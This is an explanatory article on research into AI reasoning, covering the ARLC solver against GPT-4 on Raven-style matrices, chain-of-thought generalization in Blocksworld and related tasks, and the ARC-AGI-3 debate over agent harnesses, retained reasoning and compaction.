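These formulas solve the first example puzzle from earlier. Its last row has the colours 4 and 5, so progression gives 5 + 5 − 4 = 6. The shapes in the first row are 3, 5 and 4, which sum to 12, and those in the last row are 5 and 4, which sum to 9, so distribute three gives 12 − 9 = 3.

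ARLC can learn which value belongs in which slot. During training, each slot contains a weighted mixture of eight vectors: the two visible values of the row, five values from the other rows and the neutral vector. Training shifts the weights until the predicted third values match the real ones. ARLC has five rules with 12 slots each and eight weights per slot, for a total of 480 learned parameters.

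To solve a new puzzle, ARLC applies all five rules to the two complete rows and measures how close each prediction comes to the actual third value. It then applies the rules to the last row, combines their predictions, giving the most weight to the rules that fitted best, and picks the candidate nearest to the result.

The colours in the example show why the template needs so many slots. Both complete rows are 6, 7, 8. Progression and distribute three both correctly predict the 8, the latter because 21 − 6 − 7 = 8. For the last row, however, progression gives 6 and distribute three gives 12. Camposampiero and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between distribute three and addition. Their solution uses the spare slots to check the columns. Under distribute three, the columns contain the same three values as the rows, so the first column must have the same total as a row. Here it adds up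 to 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 instead of 21. The check adds this difference to the prediction, which then no longer matches the complete rows, so distribute three is rejected.

### Learned and programmed rules

People can also set ARLC's weights by hand, which turns the formulas in the table above into a program. Hersche and colleagues tested a version programmed this way and one that learned its rules from puzzles. They trained the learned version on 3×10 matrices with values up to about 50, then tested it on the wider ranges without further training, replacing only its dictionary (the list of vectors for all possible values) with a longer one. This works because a rule such as "first value plus second value" doesn't depend on the specific values.

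The learned version's results changed considerably between the December 2024 preprint and Hersche and colleagues' later revision for a journal. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of puzzles solved and the second is accuracy on arithmetic values:

| Solver | Original, 3×3 | Range 50 | Range 100 | Range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2 / 73.6 | 82.2 / 30.4 | 79.6 / 25.1 | 76.6 / 8.4 |
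| ARLC, programmed (revision) | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 99.5 |
| ARLC, learned (preprint) | 98.4 / 99.9 | 95.0 / 81.6 | 95.0 / 78.8 | 90.6 / 61.6 |
| ARLC, learned (revision, best of five runs) | 99.1 / 99.5 | 94.6 / 99.1 | 95.1 / 98.9 | 91.6 / 97.9 |
| ARLC, learned (revision, average of five runs) | 98.6 / 99.2 | 86.3 / 95.5 | 88.0 / 96.3 | 82.8 / 95.3 |

In the preprint, the learned version got only 61.6% of arithmetic values right at range 1,000, although it had addition built in, presumably because its rules put a little weight on the wrong vectors. Larger matrices need 22 slots instead of 12, and binding multiplies the weights together. If every slot has 98% of its weight on the right vector, only 0.98²² = 64% of the final prediction is correct, and the rest is noise. The extra slots would also increase the number of parameters, from 480 in the 3×3 version to 5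 × 22 × 29 = 3,190 in the same design with ten columns.

Arithmetic accuracy at range 1,000 is much higher in the revision, averaging 95.3%, but the average run solved only 82.8% of the puzzles. If all other rules had worked perfectly, the earlier formula would give 98.8%, so the learned version must have made many errors on the rules that GPT-4 finds easy. For the preprint's arithmetic accuracy of 61.6%, the formula gives 90.6%, exactly the reported score, so nearly all of that version's errors were in arithmetic. The new training seems to have improved arithmetic but made the other rules less reliable, at least in typical runs.

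On average, the learned ARLC beat GPT-4 by four points at range 50, eight at range 100 and six at range 1,000. The much larger leads came from its best run and from the programmed version. These average results are weaker than the abstract's claim that ARLC "can maintain a high accuracy", though its advantage in arithmetic is still very large.

(The revision also changes two of GPT-4's scores on the original puzzles, for prompts that list the candidates. GPT-4 now has 46.8% with entangled prompts and 63.0% with disentangled ones, instead of 56.0% and 60.0%. Splitting the puzzle therefore helped by 16 points in that format, not by four.)

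### What each solver receives from people

| Supplied by people | GPT-4, disentangled prompts | ARLC, learned | ARLC, programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribute values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate treatment of attributes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact addition and subtraction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form of the rules | No | A template | The rules themselves |
| Training on these puzzles | No | Yes | No |

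Both GPT-4 and ARLC rely on the independence assumption, so neither could solve the made-up puzzle in which the colour rule depends on the shape. ARLC has three further advantages.

Training accounts for a good part of ARLC's lead over GPT-4 on the original puzzles. An ordinary neural network with 300,000 parameters, trained on the same kind of puzzle but without ARLC's rule template, also beat GPT-4, solving 97.6% of them. So a solver doesn't need special structure to beat a language model on a test if it has been trained on the same kind of problem.

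The structure matters more when the test differs from the training. Camposampiero and colleagues describe an experiment that left certain combinations of rule and attribute out of the training puzzles. On arithmetic in colour, the ordinary network got 48.9% right and ARLC 99.8%. GPT-3, which was not trained on these puzzles, got 65.8%. But ARLC's designers had built in this generalization by using a single set of rules for all attributes, so whatever it learns about arithmetic in size also applies to colour.

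The template also limits ARLC to rules that add and subtract whole attribute values. In layouts with several figures per cell, some rules concern which positions are occupied, and ARLC can't learn three of these. It solved 83.4% of puzzles with a 2×2 grid in each cell and 80.0% with a 3×3 grid. GPT-3 scored 83.2% and 81.8% on the same layouts, so the specialized solver had no real advantage there. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025), which presents a rival solver, also traces ARLC's remaining failures to how it represents attributes.

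A multiplication rule would be outside the template too. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a related encoding, which represents a number by a set of waves of different lengths. In this encoding, multiplying the codes of two numbers component by component adds the numbers, without any carrying. Multiplying the numbers has no such shortcut, because each component of the result depends on many components of both inputs. The choice of encoding therefore also determines which operations are easy.

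By Chollet's standard, a comparison of general ability has to control for both built-in knowledge and training. The comparison between GPT-4 and ARLC controls for neither, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text and ARLC has far more built-in knowledge of the puzzle. The results are better evidence about methods than about general ability. When a problem is known to consist of sums, a solver with addition built in works much better than a 2023 language model that has to do the sums itself.

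For the programmed version, even this conclusion is nearly trivial. Its rules for I-RAVEN-X are five handwritten formulas, which a short script using ordinary integers could also apply. The 99.7% result mainly confirms that the formulas are correct and that the vector operations implement them accurately.

ARLC has a much stronger inductive bias than the prompts, but the bias is explicit. The paper gives the template as an equation and the programmed rules in their own appendix, and Hersche and colleagues call the system "tailored and trained" for this task. Readers are unlikely to mistake ARLC's score for a measure of general reasoning ability. They could more easily make that mistake with GPT-4's 93.2%, because the score is attributed to a general model even though a person split the puzzle for it.

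A fairer comparison would give both solvers the same knowledge by listing the four rules in the prompt, and would let GPT-4 run code for the sums. If GPT-4 then solved nearly all the larger matrices, its earlier failures would have come from missing information and unreliable arithmetic. If it still failed, the cause would be difficulty matching a known rule to the numbers.

### Arithmetic in later models

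The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from June 2023, and Llama-3 from 2024. Later models do sums much better, especially when they can write out their reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues gave eight models, most of them from 2025, problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
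|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Average tokens per addition problem | 21 | 3,779 |

These numbers are far longer than the three-digit values in I-RAVEN-X, so GPT-5 could almost certainly do the sums in those puzzles. But it needed nearly 4,000 tokens to add two numbers reliably, while ARLC needs one binding operation.

Even strong models lose accuracy as the numbers get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for all of them except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made some errors, when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly. For the other models, many errors were wrong carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10. A model seems to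 have a small, independent chance p of an error at each such column, so its chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 20, that chance is 82%.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that current products often hand large calculations to a tool, though the products still make mistakes. A model that runs code gets exact addition from outside, much as ARLC gets it from its encoding. Unlike that encoding, a code tool is useful for almost any problem and contains no information about Raven's matrices, so the model still has to work out that the numbers in a row add up.

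Good arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on I-RAVEN-X. The comparison with ARLC includes no reasoning models, which Hersche and colleagues leave to a follow-up study. They mention its finding that language models did considerably worse when the puzzles included irrelevant attributes and uncertain values. On the original puzzles, o3-mini had already raised arithmetic accuracy to 86.1% without a disentangled prompt. GPT-4's 8.4% at range 1,000 comes from a 2023 model that had to answer without showing its working, so it doesn't establish a limit for language models in general.

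## Reasoning prompts tested beyond their examples

A model that learns a procedure from a solved example in its prompt should also be able to solve larger problems of the same kind, just as ARLC's addition rule works for numbers of any size. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether this happens with GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models at the time. Most of their experiments used Blocksworld, where it is easy to make a problem larger without changing its nature.

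### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. Lettered blocks stand on a table or on top of each other, and the solver has to list the actions that turn one arrangement into another. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down, unstacking it from another block and stacking it on another block. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

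Suppose C stands on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, then A, then B. This plan works:

```
unstack C from A
put down C
pick up A
stack A on C
pick up B
stack B on A
```

A program can check any such plan by simulating it, and conventional planning software solved every problem in the study. Many of the experiments used especially easy "table-to-stack" problems, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the goal's order. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, so 20 blocks take 38.

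### How specific a prompt is and how far it reaches

Stechly and colleagues compared five chain-of-thought prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

| Prompt | Content | Problems it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" | Any |
| Progression proof | Solved examples that explain why each action is allowed and describe the arrangement after it | Any planning problem in the same formal language |
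| Universal algorithm | Put all blocks on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up | All of Blocksworld |
| Stacking | Find the bottom block, then add the rest in order | Table-to-stack |
| Lexicographic stacking | The same for towers in alphabetical order | Table-to-stack with alphabetical goals |

The universal algorithm is sometimes wasteful, but its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

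The last column lists the problems that the demonstrated procedure can solve, which Stechly and colleagues call the "expected target distribution". The "effective target distribution" is the set of problems on which the prompt improves the model's answers. If models learned procedures from examples, the two would be about the same.

The first experiment tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant to cover. Only the prompts for the narrowest ranges helped much, so more specific prompts worked better but on fewer problems. In one narrow range, alphabetical towers, the model could succeed by repeatedly adding the next letter.

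### The 261 stacking problems

In the second experiment, Stechly and colleagues gave the models the same 261 table-to-stack problems with different prompts. As controls, they included solved examples without any reasoning, either from Blocksworld in general or only from table-to-stack problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
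| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General examples, no reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Table-to-stack examples, no reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The table in Stechly and colleagues' paper doesn't fit their conclusion that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the full improvement. The more specific stacking prompt raised GPT-4's score by 55.5 points, and the universal algorithm, which applies to every Blocksworld problem, raised it by 47.5. For GPT-4-Turbo the gains were 21.5 and 18 points. Claude scored 12.6 points higher with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt, a difference too large to put down to chance. GPT-4's advantage with the stacking prompt is less certain, since it amounts to 21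 problems.

The paper's conclusion fits the first experiment better, where the universal algorithm had to handle towers that needed taking apart. So the prompt did generalize beyond its examples, but mainly to an easier class of problem. The two prompts' examples also differ in size. In the printed versions, the universal algorithm's examples build towers of three and four blocks, while the stacking prompt's build towers of two and three. This could have given the universal algorithm a small advantage on tall towers.

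The larger contrast in the table is between these two prompts and all the others. The progression proof is long and careful, but it only explains why each action is allowed, and many allowed actions don't help solve the problem. The two successful prompts explain how to choose the next block, so the people who wrote them supplied the strategy for solving the problem.

### Taller towers and repeated samples

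The averages do not show how quickly accuracy dropped as the goal towers, which had between 3 and 20 blocks, grew taller than those in the examples. This happened with every prompt, even the stacking prompt, which describes a procedure for towers of any height.

Self-consistency didn't help either. Stechly and colleagues sampled five plans per problem at temperature 0.7 and took the most frequent one. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. In most cases all five plans were different, so the program chose one at random. Stechly and colleagues point out that a planning problem has far more possible answers than the multiple-choice questions on which voting had worked.

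This explains why voting rarely helped, but not why GPT-4-Turbo got worse, because choosing one of five plans at random is on average as accurate as sampling a single plan. If the original runs used a lower temperature, that difference may be responsible, since a long plan gives many chances to sample a wrong token. The number of possible answers shouldn't matter much here, because a table-to-stack problem has only one shortest plan, so two correct samples would normally be identical and win the vote. If all five plans differ, usually at most one is right.

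### Longer coin flips, letters and sums

Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo longer versions of tasks that earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting had used. For coin flips and last letters, they simply added more people or words. They also invented two variants of the letter task. The arithmetic task consists of nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. These are averages over all lengths:

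| Task | Length | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1–28 people | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letter of each word | 1–20 words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Last vowel of each word | 1–20 words | 5.8% | not tested | 27.0% |
| First letter of word 1, second of word 2, and so on | 1–20 words | 1.8% | not tested | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic | 1–29 operations | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
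| Arithmetic, with a note that all results are single digits | 1–29 operations | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

Accuracy stayed high on larger problems only in the coin-flip task. In a longer coin-flip run with up to 75 people, it first dropped below 90% at 31 people. On the other tasks, worked examples helped less as the problems grew, until the model did about as badly as without them. Adding the note about single digits raised the score with worked examples by 19 points, although the note contains no arithmetic.

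A model can copy the form of an example without its procedure, as one printed reply from GPT-4 illustrates. The task was to take the first letter of the first word and the second letter of the second, which gives "aa" for "Analy Daniel". GPT-4 found both letters but continued with the third letter of "Analy", the fourth of "Daniel" and so on, and answered "aaaiye".

### Patterns or slips

Stechly and colleagues infer from these results that the model imitates patterns in worked examples rather than learning a procedure from them. They cite the decline with length and also the errors on long lists of words, where worked examples still brought the answers closer to the right string, but the answers had the right letters in the wrong order or number. Examples with incorrect reasoning also worked almost as well as correct ones, with scores of 96.8% on coin flips and 48.2% on last letters.

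However, a model could know a procedure perfectly well and still slip somewhere in a long execution, as people do in long multiplication. As in the last-letter task, small error rates add up. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the success rate falls to s after H steps:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of success (s = 50%) at 69 steps, while one with 95% accuracy falls to that level at about 14. At 95% accuracy per action, a model would solve 14% of the 20-block towers, which take 38 actions. A small, constant error rate per step would therefore also produce a steep decline in success as tasks get longer.

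Stechly and colleagues try to rule out accumulated errors as the explanation for failures in arithmetic. They gave five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, all 118 sums of two single digits that have a single-digit result, and every model got every sum right. They argue that errors can't accumulate if the individual steps are perfect, so the models must have failed to learn the algorithm.

The argument is weaker than it looks because the arithmetic is only part of each step. The model also has to find the innermost bracket, replace it with the result and copy the rest of the expression. If it made a mistake in this other work in 3% of steps, it would get only 41% of the expressions with 29 operations right.

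*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a more direct test of slips. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn they got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

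Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones, except for the reasoning versions of Qwen3. The models Stechly and colleagues tested were not reasoning models, so good results on single steps don't show that they could carry out many steps in a row.

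### How to tell the difference

An experiment could give a model the stacking prompt and a tower of 20 blocks, but ask for only one action at a time. After each reply, a program would work out the correct arrangement and send it in a new query. If the model then chose the right action at every height, it would have the procedure, and its failures on complete plans would be errors in carrying it out. If it still went wrong above three or four blocks, the examples would not have conveyed a procedure that works for tall towers. A second test could supply the complete list of actions and ask only for the final arrangement, to measure execution alone.

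Two papers from 2025 study the question with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks of different sizes from one peg to another. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed at about the same number of disks whether or not the prompt contained the solution algorithm. The paper treats this as a limitation in following logical steps. But a model that already knew the algorithm and made mistakes carrying it out would produce the same result, because being given the algorithm would not help it.

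*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. They succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full solution has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that the models knew the procedure, but not that they can learn one from a prompt, because the program is a common textbook exercise and must have appeared often in their training data.

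In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers from scratch instead of using prompts. The models learned the universal algorithm's method, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then rebuild the towers. At each step the model received only the information it needed for that step, and a program stored the rest. The models solved over 99% of new Blocksworld problems, though only at sizes included in training. So a transformer can carry out this procedure reliably, at least when a person has designed the steps and a program keeps old text out of the model's input.

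### Blocksworld with reasoning models

The Blocksworld results from early 2024 no longer describe what models can do. The first large change came with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Its score on the small problems fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the words that describe them.

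Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems, with up to 477 blocks. Their prompt contained the rules, two solved examples from other planning tasks and a list of common mistakes. The models couldn't use tools. The table shows how many of 45 Blocksworld problems each one solved, first with ordinary words and then with random strings:

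| Solver | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 29 | 29 |

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that the model often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch. In 2024, people had to write this method into the prompt. Gemini now uses it without being told to, so the score no longer depends on whether the prompt writer knows the method.

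Gemini may still have learned the method from its training data, since Blocksworld has been a standard example for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized the puzzle even when its description used random strings. But this can't be the whole explanation for its planning ability. It never recognized four other kinds of planning task from the random strings, yet it solved 134 of those problems, almost as many as the 141 it solved when they were described in ordinary words.

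Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found a sign that Gemini 3 Pro works through the actions. When it succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions, or about 1,000 tokens at that rate. Failures were most common where the reasoning was longest, which fits the idea that the model knows the procedure but can carry it out only up to a limit.

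In most of these problems, no tower contained more than one block that mattered for the goal, so the solver could treat the towers independently. Bohnet and colleagues also tried problems with two such blocks in each tower. Gemini still solved about 58% of them, the same as before, but its plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It found the shortest plan in 10% of the problems, compared with 21% when the towers were independent. (Even the 21% is hard to square with the paper's statement that the model's successful plans are optimal.)

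The value of extra scaffolding now depends heavily on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports tests on four planning tasks, including a disguised version of Blocksworld. Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of problems on average by itself, and adding a system of agents changed this by 0.1 percentage points. The same system raised GPT-5-mini's score from 76.6% to 91.6%.

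### Training on known data

These results don't settle whether a model can apply a procedure that is new to it, because outsiders don't know what its training data contained. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on two operations applied to strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

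The models got 100% right on combinations from the training data, but only 0.01% when they had seen three of the four possible pairs of operations and had to do the fourth. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

Models sometimes wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer. APPLE becomes NCCYR after the alphabet shift and then CCYRN after the rotation, and the final result is the same in the other order. Models that had learned one order and had to use the other repeated the order they knew, so they got every intermediate step wrong but every answer right.

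Zhao and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as an inductive bias that a model learns from its training data and that fails outside it. They support this with a bound on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For an entirely new combination, Δ is 1 and the bound is more than 2B, but the error can never exceed B. So the formula is consistent with models failing on new combinations but gives no reason to expect it.

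The experiment is also a severe test, because three pairs of operations fit both the rule "apply each named operation in turn" and three unrelated routines. The models quickly learned the new combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more optimistic result. They prove that the error on a long task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its individual steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. A model can therefore solve a kind of problem it has never seen if every step looks like one from its training. In their experiments, models trained on short chains of operations could also do longer chains and new combinations if they wrote out the current state at each step.

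The two studies are compatible if performance depends on how familiar each step is. This may also explain the results on tall towers in Blocksworld. The rule for choosing the next block stays the same, but with 20 blocks the model has to find that block in a much longer list than any in the examples.

### Learning to combine skills

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied what kind of training helps a model with longer problems. They trained language models with four to eight billion parameters to update data structures such as lists and search trees, some on single insertions and deletions and others on whole sequences of them. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

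They also compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, with training on program-generated written solutions. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on written solutions worked well at the trained lengths, but accuracy fell sharply beyond them. Reinforcement learning held up better on longer problems. Worked examples in a prompt resemble the written solutions, though a model learns from them without changing its weights.

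Results on reinforcement learning are mixed when the test requires new combinations:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often reached more than 69% on separate mathematical skills but still struggled with problems that needed two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to chain problems together only if its earlier training had already included some chained problems.
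- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes models that practiced reaching a target number by combining three or four given numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could then solve nearly 70% of the puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.
- In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps also solved longer ones, of up to 11 steps.

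The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because most of the successes involve more steps of a familiar kind, while most of the failures involve combining skills that the model had only practiced separately. The number puzzles are a partial exception, because those models also learned patterns of operations that the researchers had removed from the training data.

Examples of failure can also help. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained a model on Blocksworld problems that need up to 16 actions and tested it on problems of up to 42. The training data included correct solutions as well as wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last point from which the goal was still reachable. The model's success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions. The worked examples in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld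 prompts contain no wrong moves, so a model that made one had no demonstration of how to recover.

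## Agent harnesses and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

In the Blocksworld tests, a model wrote its whole plan in one reply. An agent takes one action at a time and sees the result before it chooses the next. The program that runs it, the harness, works in a loop:

1. Collect the latest observation, such as a screen or the output of a command.
2. Build a prompt from the observation, some instructions and whatever the harness has kept from earlier steps.
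3. Query the model and find the chosen action in its reply.
4. Carry out the action, store the result and start again.

A harness can help the model at each step, for instance by using code to turn a screen into a list of objects, providing a search program, or including an instruction to try every button first. It also controls what the model remembers, which matters far more over a hundred queries than in a single one. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games for testing agents, has led to a dispute about which of these contributions should count towards a model's score.

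### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark's 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a key, click a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. In one game, FT09, small patterned tiles indicate which of the tiles around them must match a reference colour. Players have to discover this by clicking (Lehmann and Vahdati, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026).

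The score compares the agent with people who were also new to the game. If h is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it, and the agent takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

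(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 25%

Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

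### The case against special harnesses

All models in that first test received the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives two reasons for leaving out special harnesses. First, someone who knows the public games can build their solutions into the code. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying moves that people had recorded. Second, someone who knows only what kind of games these are can still write strategies for them, which would raise the score without improving the model at anything else. The foundation wants to measure the model, not the human intelligence behind the harness, and argues that future general systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". Chollet similarly argued on X that if ordinary people can play a new game without help, a general AI should manage it too, according to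 The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The paper supports this position with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while the researchers had access to only three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. A team from Duke University wrote one that lets the model run Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. ARC Prize then tested this harness on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

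The Decoder describes this as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But according to the paper, the Duke team had seen neither game, since TR87 was not among the three development games. The harness therefore worked almost perfectly on one new game and failed completely on another, which doesn't support the foundation's conclusion that success on games the developers have seen doesn't carry over to others.

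The team's overall score also suggests a good deal of transfer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for harnesses, has an entry from the same four Duke researchers with an average of 50.2% on the public games. Over 25 games that adds up to 1,255 points. Even if the three development games contributed the maximum of 300, the other 22 must have averaged at least 43%. (The score is self-reported, and the estimate assumes that the team had still worked with only three games.)

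The replay harness is a better argument for the foundation's rule because it shows that a public score can be perfect even if the model does nothing, much as a hard-coded solver can pass an IQ test. The Duke harness is a harder case because its tool for searching the model's own history contains no solution to any game.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official test was distorting the results. Its leading model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, although it could beat commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two features of the foundation's harness.

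The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and kept only the frames, the moves and the model's short visible replies. If Sol worked out the tile rule in FT09 but didn't mention it in its reply, it had to work it out again on the next move. With "retained reasoning", the earlier reasoning stays in the model's input.

The other feature was a 175,000-character limit on the history, beyond which the harness dropped the oldest text. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit leaves room for about 42 frames. The sixth level of VC33 alone takes people about 50 actions. "Compaction" replaces the old history with a summary that the model writes, so the rules it discovered on early levels can survive after the frames are gone.

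With both settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting contains information about grids, colours or goals. The same code would work for a long conversation about a tax return, and OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The settings do have an inductive bias, because they assume that earlier thoughts will be useful later. This assumption suits games whose rules carry over from level to level, but it suits most long tasks equally well, so the bias is not specific to ARC-AGI-3.

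OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it reports results for the two settings only in combination. But the comparison is sound, because the model and the games were the same in both runs. If Sol had been trained on some of the public games, that would have helped it in both runs.

The official harness was not neutral either, since it relied on models writing everything they needed to remember in their visible replies. Human testers had no such restriction because they could remember their earlier thoughts. However, the foundation told models that their full reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model capable of using that information could have kept notes in its replies.

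### Which setting helps

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested when forgetting matters. In short artificial tasks, a cheap OpenAI model needed a fact that appeared much earlier. With the full history, it always answered correctly. When the harness dropped the early turns but let the model look the fact up again, it still solved all 200 tasks, though with more effort. When it couldn't look the fact up, it solved 15 of 200, about as many as it would by guessing. A rule that an agent has worked out for itself often can't be looked up either, because no later screen displays it.

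Lencevicius then changed one part of the ARC-AGI-3 harness at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| Old turns | Model invited to take notes | Earlier reasoning retained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summaries and notes together recovered most of the difference without any retained reasoning. This suggests that the difference depends on whether the model's conclusions are preserved in some form, and that retaining the private reasoning is only one way to preserve them.

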